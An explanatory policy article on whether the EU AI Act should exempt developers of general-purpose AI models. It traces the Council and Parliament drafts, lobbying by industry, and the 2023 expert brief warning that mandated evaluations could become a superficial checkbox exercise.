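# Whether the EU AI Act should exempt general-purpose AI models, and how required evaluations can become a checkbox exercise

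## How the AI Act works and what an exemption would mean

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and lawmakers amended it in July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, summarizes the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. Parts of the law already apply, and the rest will apply by 2028.

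Since the early drafts of the AI Act, people have disagreed about whether the companies that develop general-purpose AI models should have legal duties, or only the companies that build products on those models. They have also disagreed about what a developer must do to find out whether a model is dangerous, and who decides that it has done enough. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) opposed an exemption for developers and warned that a law endorsing narrow methods of evaluation could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise".

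The two disputes are connected because rejecting an exemption leaves open what counts as an adequate risk assessment. Until someone settles that, a duty to assess a model's risks has little content. If a weak test is enough, a developer with duties may do little more than one without them.

### From the developer to the person affected

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's Q&A on the Act explains that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model.

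Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it. A software company uses the model to build a product that ranks job applications. A supermarket chain buys the product, which ranks one applicant near the bottom. Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, has names for most of these parties. The developer is the provider of the model. The software company is a downstream provider because it integrates a model into its own system. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The applicant, who has probably never heard of the developer or the software company, is the person affected.

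AI value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles fixed in the Act, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds the fine-tuner, a company that trains an existing model further for a narrower job. One firm can also hold several positions at once, as when a developer sells its own chatbot.

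Under Article 25, a company that buys an AI system can also become its provider. If the supermarket had ranked applicants with a general chatbot that nobody sold for hiring, it would have become the provider of the resulting hiring system, with all of a provider's duties.

The argument over exemption depends on what each company in this chain knows and can do. Suppose the hiring product ranks women below equally qualified men. The developer chose the training data and can change the model, but may not know that the product exists. The software company knows what the product is for and can test its rankings, but usually cannot inspect the model's training data. The supermarket sees only a ranked list. People who think the fault lies mostly in the model will want duties placed on the developer, while those who mostly blame its use will want them placed on the companies downstream. Gebru and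 colleagues argued that some harms originate in the model and that nobody downstream can fully repair them.

### The logic of EU product law

EU law has an established method for making goods such as machinery and medical devices safe, and the AI Act extends it to AI. The method starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore has considerable influence over how its own product is classified.

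An AI system's purpose determines which of four risk tiers it falls into. The top tier consists of banned practices, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring. High-risk systems, the second tier, must meet the strictest product requirements. In the third tier, systems such as chatbots and deep-fake generators must be clearly identified as AI. All other systems carry no duties under the Act, and an estimate made while the Commission was preparing its proposal put 85% of AI systems in this tier.

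An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as some medical devices do. Or it may have a use on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The supermarket's product is high-risk in the second way, since the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Its provider must run a risk management system, manage the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the product in an EU database. The provider must also show that the product meets the requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment.

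These requirements are broad. An obligation to manage risk does not specify which tests to run or what score is good enough. That detail comes from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. According to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the law sets out what a system must achieve, and the standards define concrete ways of achieving it.

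Harmonised standards are voluntary, but providers have a strong reason to follow them. Under Article 40, a high-risk system or general-purpose AI model that conforms to a published harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. The people who write the standard therefore decide, for most practical purposes, what the law requires. If no suitable standard exists, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications instead.

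Article 53 lets providers of general-purpose AI models rely on a voluntary code of practice, dated July 2025, until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The standards for high-risk systems came late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, cites the delay among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. As of December 2026, the developer in the hiring example therefore has specific duties in force, while most of the software company's duties have not started, which is nearly the reverse of what the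 first draft envisaged.

### Why general-purpose AI fits the method badly

This method depends entirely on the intended purpose, and a general-purpose AI model does not have one in the usual sense. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, observe that such AI is hard to place in any tier because it has no specific purpose on which to base a risk category. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in the subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, describe the same difficulty as fitting a square peg into a round hole.

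Lawmakers could leave the model unregulated until someone gives it a purpose, treat it as having every purpose its provider does not rule out, or drop purpose as the test and attach duties to the model itself. The adopted Act takes the last approach for models, in a separate chapter. It adds extra duties for the most capable models, which it identifies partly by the amount of computation used in training.

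For finished systems, the Commission now leans towards the middle course. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for comment in May, cover providers that present a general-purpose system as useful for nearly anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Under the draft, those uses count as part of the intended purpose, so the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the provider's marketing promotes them. This is the Commission's reading, and it would not bind the courts even in final form.

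### Who makes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a draft law. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each settle a position on the draft, and both must approve the same final text. Negotiators from all three institutions work out that text in closed meetings called trilogues. Outsiders can read the opening positions and the result, but they see little of the bargaining.

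European Sources Online dates the Council's position on the AI Act to 6 December 2022, the Parliament's to 14 June 2023 and the informal deal to 9 December 2023. The idea of an exemption took different forms during this process, which is one reason people arguing about "the exemption" have sometimes meant different things.

### What "exempt" has meant

The simplest exemption would give the developer of the model no duties. The Commission's 2021 draft had this effect implicitly, because it tied high-risk status to use. A model with no predetermined use did not qualify as high-risk, and Gebru and colleagues read the draft as making its developer responsible only if the developer substantially adapted it for a high-risk use. In the hiring example, the software company would be responsible for the whole product, including whatever the model had learned in training.

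A conditional exemption lets a developer opt out of duties that would otherwise apply. Under the Council's 2022 position, a developer could avoid the requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information, provided it had no sufficient reason to think that anyone would misuse the system. The developer in the example would write that its model is not for recruitment, and the requirements would no longer apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called the provision a loophole and asked lawmakers to leave it out.

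The law keeps a much narrower version of the Council's provision. When a customer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, Article 25 requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exception removes only the duty to help the customer, and the separate duties of model providers still apply.

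The remaining sense of "exemption" is self-regulation, in which developers make commitments in codes of conduct instead of having duties under the statute. France, Germany and Italy argued for this approach in the negotiations of late 2023, for what were then called foundation models (roughly the same thing as general-purpose AI models). The 2025 code of practice is also voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it still has legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. Under self-regulation, it would have no such duties.

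### Kinds of evaluation, and checkbox compliance

Evaluation, in the broad sense, is any structured attempt to find out what a model can do, tends to do or may cause. Several different activities go by that name:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare one model with another.
- Red teaming is an open-ended search for failures, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful or forbidden.
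- An audit is a check of a product, or of a company's procedures and records, against stated criteria.
- An impact assessment is an analysis, usually before release, of whom a system might harm, how, and what its owner will do about it.
- Documentation is the written record of how developers built and tested a model, and of its known limits.

Benchmarks, red teaming and audits are poor substitutes for one another. A benchmark can measure only what its makers thought to test. Red teaming can find failures that nobody expected, but the results depend on the testers' skill and time, and two exercises are hard to compare. An audit of records may confirm that a company ran its tests without showing that they were the right tests.

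Checkbox compliance means completing the required steps and documents without learning or changing anything that bears on the risk. A company that does this has still followed the rules. It helps to ask of any required check whether a bad result was possible and, if so, whether it would have changed what the company did.

A company can pass a required test without learning that its model works badly for some people. Suppose a rule requires a face recognition model to identify at least 95% of the people in a test set of 1,000, made up of 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The model correctly identifies 99% of the majority (891 people) and 70% of the minority (70 people). It passes with an overall score of 96.1%, although it fails for 30% of the minority. Gebru and colleagues pointed to this pattern in face recognition, one of the areas where benchmarks were most mature.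 For newer kinds of model, such as those that generate text, they found very few agreed evaluation methods.

If a harmonised standard adopted the 95% rule as its measure of accuracy, the model above would be presumed to conform, and its provider would have little legal reason to check the scores for each group. Better tests might appear the following year, but this presumption of conformity would stay with the published standard until someone revised it.

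If the test is left open, companies cannot tell in advance whether they have complied, and a regulator has trouble proving that one of them fell short. Small firms probably suffer most, since they can least afford lawyers to argue over what "adequate" means. Gebru and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They wanted standardised documentation because they thought regulators would otherwise have almost nothing to examine, and they objected only to treating it as a complete evaluation.

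## The first proposals to leave general-purpose AI out, 2021 to 2022

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no article on general-purpose AI. The Commission saw no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

The Commission had settled on this approach in a February 2020 White Paper, which proposed judging risk by sector and intended use. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick attribute the Commission's use of the same approach in 2021 to path dependence, in which earlier choices had shaped a text that no longer fitted the technology. The proposal did require a company like OpenAI to respect the bans and, if it ran a chatbot, to tell people they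 were talking to a machine. But the strict requirements for high-risk systems did not apply to its model.

### A small firm with a large company's model

Suppose a firm with eight employees sells CV-screening software. The software sends each CV and the job description to a large company's language model, which returns a score. Under the 2021 proposal, the small firm would have had to meet every high-risk requirement for the finished product, while the large company would not have had to meet any.

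The small firm can do some of this work well. It can keep logs, write instructions for recruiters and have a person review the scores. It can also test the model with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and it might find that applicants with Muslim names score lower. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a brief by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, cites research that found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3.

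The firm can delete the names, but the model may react the same way to a line about volunteering at a mosque. The firm can find such clues only by guessing and testing. It cannot search the training data for the cause or retrain the model, and the large company may change the model next month. The firm would still have to declare that its product met the requirements on data and accuracy.

Over the next twenty months the Council redrew the line between the two companies:

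| Text | Large company (model) | Small firm (CV-screening product) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No high-risk duties | All duties of a high-risk provider |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | No duties, under an express article | All duties, even if it leaves the model unchanged |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, which it assesses itself, unless it excludes high-risk uses | Nearly all duties, with a claim to information |
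| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements once the Commission has adapted them, unless it excludes high-risk uses | Nearly all duties, with a claim to information |

### The Council's drafts

National governments chair the Council in six-month turns, and the government in the chair drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia drafted the first of these, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Dated 29 November, it added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems. Selling or using such a system would not, on its own, bring it under the regulation. Anyone who built it into a product with a regulated purpose would become the provider, "with or without modifying it". The same rule would apply to open-source systems.

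Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the recital that gives the reasoning, which is that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The Commission had not dealt with these systems, and Slovenia's proposal explicitly excluded them. Little changed for the small firm, except that it could no longer argue that the large company shared the role of provider.

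France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the article. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dealt with the missing purpose by changing one definition. For general-purpose systems, "intended purpose" would mean *possible* use as a high-risk system or as part of one. Since a language model can score CVs, the large company would have duties under this text even if it had never considered recruitment.

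These duties covered risk management, data quality, technical documentation, most of the information owed to customers, and accuracy and security. France left out logging and human oversight, which depend heavily on how a customer sets up the product. The large company would assess itself, and no outsider had to look at the model before it went on sale. The company would check its documentation against the requirements and then its development process against the documentation.

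The small firm became entitled to the information it needed for its own compliance. However, the large company could protect its trade secrets, and it might well count the details of its training data among them. France also exempted small and medium-sized companies from the new duties, but only as makers of general-purpose systems. This exemption didn't help a small firm building on someone else's model. It could have helped a laboratory with a powerful model of its own, since EU law can treat a company with up to 249 employees as medium-sized. At most, our firm of eight would have escaped the separate duty to run a quality management system, because the draft exempted the very smallest businesses from it.

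The French text also introduced the exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they do so in good faith. France's position changed again in late 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation.

Governments disagreed about the French draft from the start. Some welcomed it and others wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the regulation altogether, according to Council minutes from 17 May 2022 that Schyns obtained.

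The Czech government, which chaired the Council next, postponed the dispute. The version of 23 September, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), no longer applied the requirements directly. The Commission would first study their impact and then adopt an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it issues under a law already in force. The Czech government said it wanted to fit the requirements to the characteristics of general-purpose systems.

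The final version of 25 November, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022), kept this design. Ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's general approach, its negotiating position. It restored two requirements that the French text had dropped, logging and human oversight. But the Commission could adapt all the requirements, and it had up to 18 months after the law's entry into force to do so. Counted from the Act's actual entry into force, that deadline would have been 1 February 2026.

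The drafts show that the Council had been working on how to treat general-purpose AI for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Member states' ambassadors had agreed the Council's final text on 18 November. Some later accounts still treat these provisions as a reaction to ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers saw the gap after its release, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) places the Council's proposal just after the launch.

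If the large company in the example allowed recruitment in its instructions, it had to cooperate with the small firm and, once the implementing act applied, meet the adapted requirements. If a sentence in the instructions excluded all high-risk uses, the entire article on the large company's duties did not apply, including the duty to share information. The small firm would then have to find another model, or break the terms and carry the legal responsibility alone. If the large company learned of the misuse, it had to take "necessary and proportionate" steps to stop it, which could mean ending the firm's access.

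The small firm, too, might have avoided the high-risk requirements. The general approach exempted systems on the high-risk list if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The firm could argue that its scores only assist the recruiter, but that would be hard to defend if the recruiter reads only the twenty CVs with the highest scores.

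### The case for an exemption, and the replies

Companies objected mainly that risk depends on use. A model that scores job applicants can also write birthday invitations, but only the first use can deprive somebody of a job. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". OpenAI made the same point about GPT-3 in a seven-page white paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials that September (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained that broad regulation of such systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

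This is a good argument against treating every model as a high-risk product, but a weaker one for giving developers no duties. The Future of Life Institute replied that one flaw in a general-purpose system could affect hundreds of products. If a model scores Muslim applicants lower, every screening product built on it may inherit the problem, and it is probably less work for the developer to check for it once than for each customer to check separately. OpenAI itself accepted in the white paper that customers could put GPT-3's capabilities to high-risk uses.

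Developers also said they could not foresee what customers would do. Microsoft wrote in an open letter to the Czech presidency that it saw "no way of being able to comply" with the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. Google thought the rules on data, human oversight and transparency might be impossible to meet in practice. The US government raised similar doubts in a paper it sent to the presidency in September 2022. Their concern was valid, particularly for human oversight, because a developer with thousands of customers cannot know what a recruiter will see on the screen or how much time the recruiter will have to question a score.

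The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse, much as product safety law already considers "reasonably foreseeable use", and to keep checking for new risks after release. Developers would meet the accuracy and security requirements in full and the others "to the fullest extent possible". The institute admitted that nobody could foresee every use, and its brief describes how GPT-3 had surprised its developers by learning to write simple programs. But developers could easily foresee some high-risk uses, such as recruitment, which was on the proposal's list.

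A related argument was that duties should fall on whoever controls how the model is used. The small firm decides what to ask the model, which jobs to cover and how recruiters see the results. Marian Croak, a Google vice president, said at a Politico event in April 2022 that the law should distinguish more clearly between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. The trade association Digital Europe wanted the companies to be free to divide these responsibilities by contract.

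But the two companies share control, so the institute said the law could treat both as providers. It drew on ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, which warned that an exemption would make downstream companies fully responsible for damage even though they would depend on the developer's help. Contracts might not fix this, because a firm with eight employees has little bargaining power against one of the largest companies in the world and may have to accept its standard terms.

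The institute also wanted an outside body to assess each model before release, whereas the French text relied on self-assessment. It wrote that this "would guarantee" that the systems were accurate, robust and secure. That claim is too strong, because a model can pass a general test of accuracy and still score CVs badly. The small firm would therefore still have to test its own product.

The remaining argument was about the burden on developers. BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to create, warned in a September 2022 letter that developers "large and small" would face requirements that were sometimes technically impossible to meet. Allied for Startups, a lobby group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter and noted that the rules would cover many European startups. BusinessEurope added that nobody knew how the rules would affect open source.

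For companies like the CV-screening firm, the cost argument mostly counts against an exemption, which would leave them with all the compliance work. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, advised its members not to sign BSA's letter. The worry about cost was more reasonable for small companies that build models themselves, and the French exemption for small companies dealt with much of it. The open-source objection got the weakest answer. The French definition expressly covered open-source systems, and it was unclear whether the small-company exemption would protect a university or a group of volunteers. The Future of Life Institute's brief did not discuss the matter.

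On narrower points, OpenAI asked in its paper for freedom to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first. The need for quick updates is a problem for any scheme that requires outside approval, including the institute's, but less so for the Council's drafts, under which developers assessed themselves. OpenAI also argued that drafting a job description should not count as high-risk. That seems right, since a recruiter can correct a bad description before anyone applies, whereas an applicant whom the software ranks last may never find out.

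OpenAI also described its safeguards at length in the paper and worried that the proposed wording might "inadvertently" make all its systems high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who reviewed the paper for Perrigo, summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

### Lobbying

Most of the company positions above are public because Schyns and Perrigo obtained documents through freedom of information requests. By Schyns's count, members of the European Parliament had reported 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings, and academics, think tanks and civil society groups together for about a quarter. Google had the most meetings (28), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC (18) and Microsoft (14).

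These figures are incomplete. Only the members leading the work on a law had to report their meetings, and some did so only after Schyns contacted them. Parliamentary assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report theirs. The Council, where the general-purpose provisions took shape, published nothing comparable.

Schyns concluded that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect", but conceded that secrecy in the Council made it hard to establish how. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, since BSA's letter, the US government's paper and OpenAI's white paper all date from September 2022, when the Czech presidency replaced direct requirements with a later implementing act. But governments had already been divided in May, and postponement is a common way to settle such a division. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. Microsoft had asked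 for no section on general-purpose AI at all, and BusinessEurope (2022) was still "gravely troubled" by the direction of the law on 30 November, a week before ministers adopted the text.

The Parliament did not agree either. In 2022 the Greens and the Left proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, which would have given the large company in the example the full set of duties. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developer to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the centre-right EPP would have added risk management, data governance and transparency. The conservative ECR group copied the opening of Slovenia's Article 52a almost word for word, within weeks of France deleting it from the Council's draft. By early 2023 the negotiators had settled on none of these proposals and had marked general-purpose AI for separate treatment in the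 margin of their working text.

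## The experts' case against an exemption, April 2023

The Parliament was still working on its position when a group of researchers published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* on 13 April 2023. Four of the eight people who led the work came from institutes that study the social harms of AI: Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna from the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West from the AI Now Institute. The others were Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face (a company that hosts openly available models), Mehtab Khan of Yale and the independent researcher Zeerak Talat. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 individuals and institutions that signed in support. None of the signatories listed OpenAI, Google or Microsoft as an employer.

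In *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, Hendrix (2023) reports West as saying that the discussions behind the brief began before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT then made the question urgent. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The dispute, which had mostly concerned a component that one company sells to another, now also concerned a product that millions of people used directly.

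By mid-March the members leading the Parliament's work were proposing duties for developers and international benchmarks for compliance. According to Fortune (2023), the Parliament and the Council roughly agreed on general-purpose AI. A complete exemption was therefore no longer the most likely outcome. But developers could still avoid these duties through a narrow definition, a disclaimer or an easy test, and three of the brief's five claims address these loopholes.

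### How wide the category should be

Gebru and colleagues worried about "overfitting to the concerns of the day" and wanted the law to cover more than chatbots. They wanted the category to include translation, speech recognition and face recognition, as well as statistical models that a customer could adapt to predict health risks from hospital data or to allocate welfare benefits. Such tools can do harm whether or not they are new. West's example of the category was Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which other companies build into their own products.

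The experts recommended the Council's definition of general-purpose AI, which lists functions such as speech recognition and "pattern detection" and then adds "and others". This was a poor choice, and even their allies had objections. Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*, a brief for ALLAI, noted that almost all current AI systems detect patterns. She thought it virtually impossible to define general-purpose AI without creating loopholes. The Council's definition also depended on what the provider intended. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which came out of a workshop with the University of Amsterdam, asked lawmakers to remove references to intent so that outsiders could apply the definition objectively. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, had signed the April brief.

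Industry objected to the cost. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a September position paper, Microsoft complained that the Council would in effect treat every system without a specific purpose as high-risk, although many posed little risk. This is a fair objection to imposing heavy duties on a wide category, and Gebru and colleagues had little answer to it because they never specified how heavy the duties should be. In Mozilla's press release, Kak called for general-purpose AI models to be regulated as high-risk, which the brief itself did not request.

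Lawmakers accepted only part of the argument for a wide category. The adopted definition, which *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) quotes, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", so it is not limited to chatbots. But the Commission's 2025 guidance is much narrower than the brief's list. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model must have taken more than 10²³ calculations to train and must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A face recognition service fails that test, even if many companies build on it. The high-risk rules still cover many uses of such a service, but those duties fall on the finished system's provider.

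### Flaws that begin in the model

Developers should have duties of their own only if some problems are theirs to fix, so the case for those duties depends on how a flaw gets from a model into a product. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model reproduces patterns in its training data. If the data often connects Muslims with violence, that connection ends up spread across the parameters, with no single entry to delete.

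Every customer then gets the same parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts them, but usually with far less data than the original training. A company that only sends requests over the internet cannot change them at all. The developer's design choices also reach every customer. If the developer collects mostly English text, the model will probably be worse at Estonian in every product built on it.

Gebru and colleagues cited research on hate speech, biased worldviews, and models that had memorised phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Suppose a bank's help line, a homework tutor and a dating app all use a model that has memorised a private phone number from a web page. The developer can remove the page from its data before training the next version. The bank has never seen the training data, so it has no list of private numbers to block. It can block every answer that contains a phone number,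 but then its customers cannot get the number of their local branch.

Sometimes the harm comes before there is any product. In the interview with Hendrix, Khan gave the example of a model that imitates musicians without paying them. A regulator would have to look at where the developer got its data and what the licences allowed, neither of which a downstream company can change later.

Downstream companies can still prevent a good deal of harm. The bank can restrict its help line to answers from its own documents, which should reduce invented answers. It can also have staff check anything that affects an account. Filters can catch much of the crudest abuse. In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted strict duties for developers but thought deployers were best placed to handle human oversight, logging and extra accuracy tests for a particular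 high-risk use.

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion from the brief's. It argues that harm often emerges when people use AI rather than during training, and therefore recommends concentrating on specific tasks for most regulatory purposes until there is more evidence. The argument is right about many harms, and Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the harms they listed "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". Their examples show that models had these flaws, but not that every downstream remedy fails.

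Gahntz made a more careful version of the claim four months later in Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to the Parliament's negotiators. He wrote that some risks depend on how a model is used and should be dealt with at the application level, while the original developer is the best or only party to deal with others. This version is sound, and it is enough to rule out a complete exemption, which would make sense only if the developer were never the right party to deal with a risk.

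### Duties across the product cycle

Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to apply at every stage, from collecting, cleaning and labelling data to testing the model and putting it to use. They noted that many products stay tied to the developer after release, for instance through its cloud service. If the law covered only applications, developers could profit from downstream uses without being responsible for them. They would also have a strong incentive to supply unbranded models for other companies to sell under their own names. West thought this arrangement could give everyone "plausible deniability", since each company knows only part of the chain.

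Microsoft still maintained that developers cannot foresee most uses, and it asked lawmakers to replace "reasonably foreseeable risks" in the Parliament's text with "identified" risks. But that wording would reward developers for not looking for risks, because risks that nobody looks for don't get identified. Microsoft had a better point about interpretability and predictability, which depend heavily on how customers build their applications.

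Muller tested the argument about foresight by asking whether a developer could meet each of the draft's high-risk requirements. She found that a developer could meet nearly all of them if "foreseeable use" replaced intended purpose. The main exception was a rule that two people must confirm certain identifications, which only the user of a system can follow. She also thought that some requirements, such as logging, were impossible to meet downstream unless the developer had built in the means. That seems too strict, because a customer can record what it sends to a model and what comes back, though not what happens inside. Muller did not address whether it was technically possible for anyone to meet the requirements.

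Brakel and Uuk had a more practical answer, proposing that developers check their customers as banks do. A developer would ask each customer how it planned to use the model, check from time to time that this was still true, and restrict access if it found a risk. Microsoft had already proposed something similar for sensitive uses. A large developer would learn the business plans of small companies that may compete with it, so Brakel and Uuk wanted limits on what it could find out.

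The case for duties throughout the product cycle is much stronger for a company that sells access to its model than for volunteers who publish an open-source model for anyone to download. The volunteers may never learn who uses it, and they can't withdraw the copies. In the August letter, Gahntz asked for lighter duties for such groups, though not for Mozilla's own commercial work. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that AI Now's brief did not consider open-source models separately.

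### Why a disclaimer should not be enough

The Council's clause would have let developers avoid their duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions. Gebru and colleagues compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to inform people how companies use their data. A disclaimer also leaves the model unchanged, so the private phone number is still in it, and the developer has less reason to look for it before release. AlgorithmWatch, Gahntz, and Brakel and Uuk all wanted the clause removed.

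The clause had a sensible purpose, since a developer that honestly does not want its model to rank job applicants should be able to say so. It did not protect developers with sufficient reason to expect misuse, but a developer could avoid having such a reason by never asking customers how they used its model.

A disclaimer can reasonably limit a developer's responsibility for a use the developer has ruled out. But Gebru and colleagues were right that it should not cover the choice of training data, which the developer made before anyone used the model. Even Microsoft asked lawmakers to delete the clause, although it also wanted to delete the duties that the clause let developers avoid.

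Disclaimers still matter for finished systems under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies the guidelines to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, so an agent's provider would also have to exclude high-risk uses consistently.

### The warning about evaluation

Gebru and colleagues wrote that no stable "state of the art" existed for evaluating general-purpose AI. A proper test for bias, for example, would have to cover many groups and several kinds of bias, and would differ between countries and uses. Since a model can do so many things, no benchmark could show that it works for all of them. Each new generation of models also changed what people needed to measure.

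The evidence for this was good. Gahntz added that benchmarks go out of date quickly and that developers often write the benchmarks for their own models. Muller described problems even among specialists in fairness, many of whom had used, without checking it, a dataset about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Later work suggested that a processing error had inflated the reoffending rate in that dataset by more than 24%. Microsoft also described the market for outside audits of AI as "nascent" and short of expertise.

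Gebru and colleagues next predicted in the brief that a test named in the law could become a checkbox exercise. A developer might even train its model to do well on that test. This is plausible, but they gave no case where it had happened, so the evidence has to come from older laws that require checks.

Gahntz had the same worry about outside experts. The Parliament's text of June 2023 told developers to involve independent experts but did not define independence or say what the experts should do. A developer might have complied by consulting a friendly expert for an afternoon. Gahntz wanted the requirement spelled out. Microsoft, which also complained that it was unclear who would qualify, wanted it deleted.

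Business groups also opposed fixed requirements. Polish Confederation Lewiatan's *EU AI Act* (2023) objected to "unrealistic, prescriptive requirements" and preferred a flexible approach based on best practices. The employers wanted more freedom for companies, whereas Gebru and colleagues wanted more scrutiny than a fixed test provides. Removing the test without replacing it would therefore satisfy only the employers.

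The brief also called for wide consultation with civil society, researchers and others outside industry. Choosing a test involves deciding which harms matter, for instance how much worse a hiring model may perform for one group in return for a better average. The people who would bear the errors should have a say in that decision, and developers have an interest in tests they can pass. This is a better reason for wide consultation than the unsettled science, which lawmakers could leave to scientists. Gebru and colleagues did not say who should decide if the people consulted disagree.

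AlgorithmWatch made the more specific proposal that the Commission set out the method for impact assessments in a delegated act, a binding set of rules that the Commission adopts under powers the law gives it. Experts, civil society and affected groups would help write it. AlgorithmWatch opposed using technical standards instead because industry was so strongly represented in the bodies that write them.

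This makes enforcement difficult. If a developer tests its model for bias only in English and a regulator considers that inadequate, the developer can cite Gebru and colleagues as evidence that experts have not agreed on a method. The regulator then has to show that a reasonable developer would have done more.

AlgorithmWatch's proposal to reverse the burden of proof would help here. Where harm was plausible, the company would have to show that it had done all it reasonably could. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to test each model on a range of benchmarks and certify it before release. That would be easier to enforce, but the auditors would need an agreed list of benchmarks and some idea of a passing score, so the evaluation could again become a checkbox exercise. A law could make certain tests a minimum and also require developers to keep looking for other problems. The brief's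 position is compatible with this approach, but Gebru and colleagues did not develop it.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

The people who opposed an exemption disagreed most about which dangers mattered. On 22 March 2023, three weeks before the brief, the Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In it, the institute asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization to machines that might eventually outsmart it.

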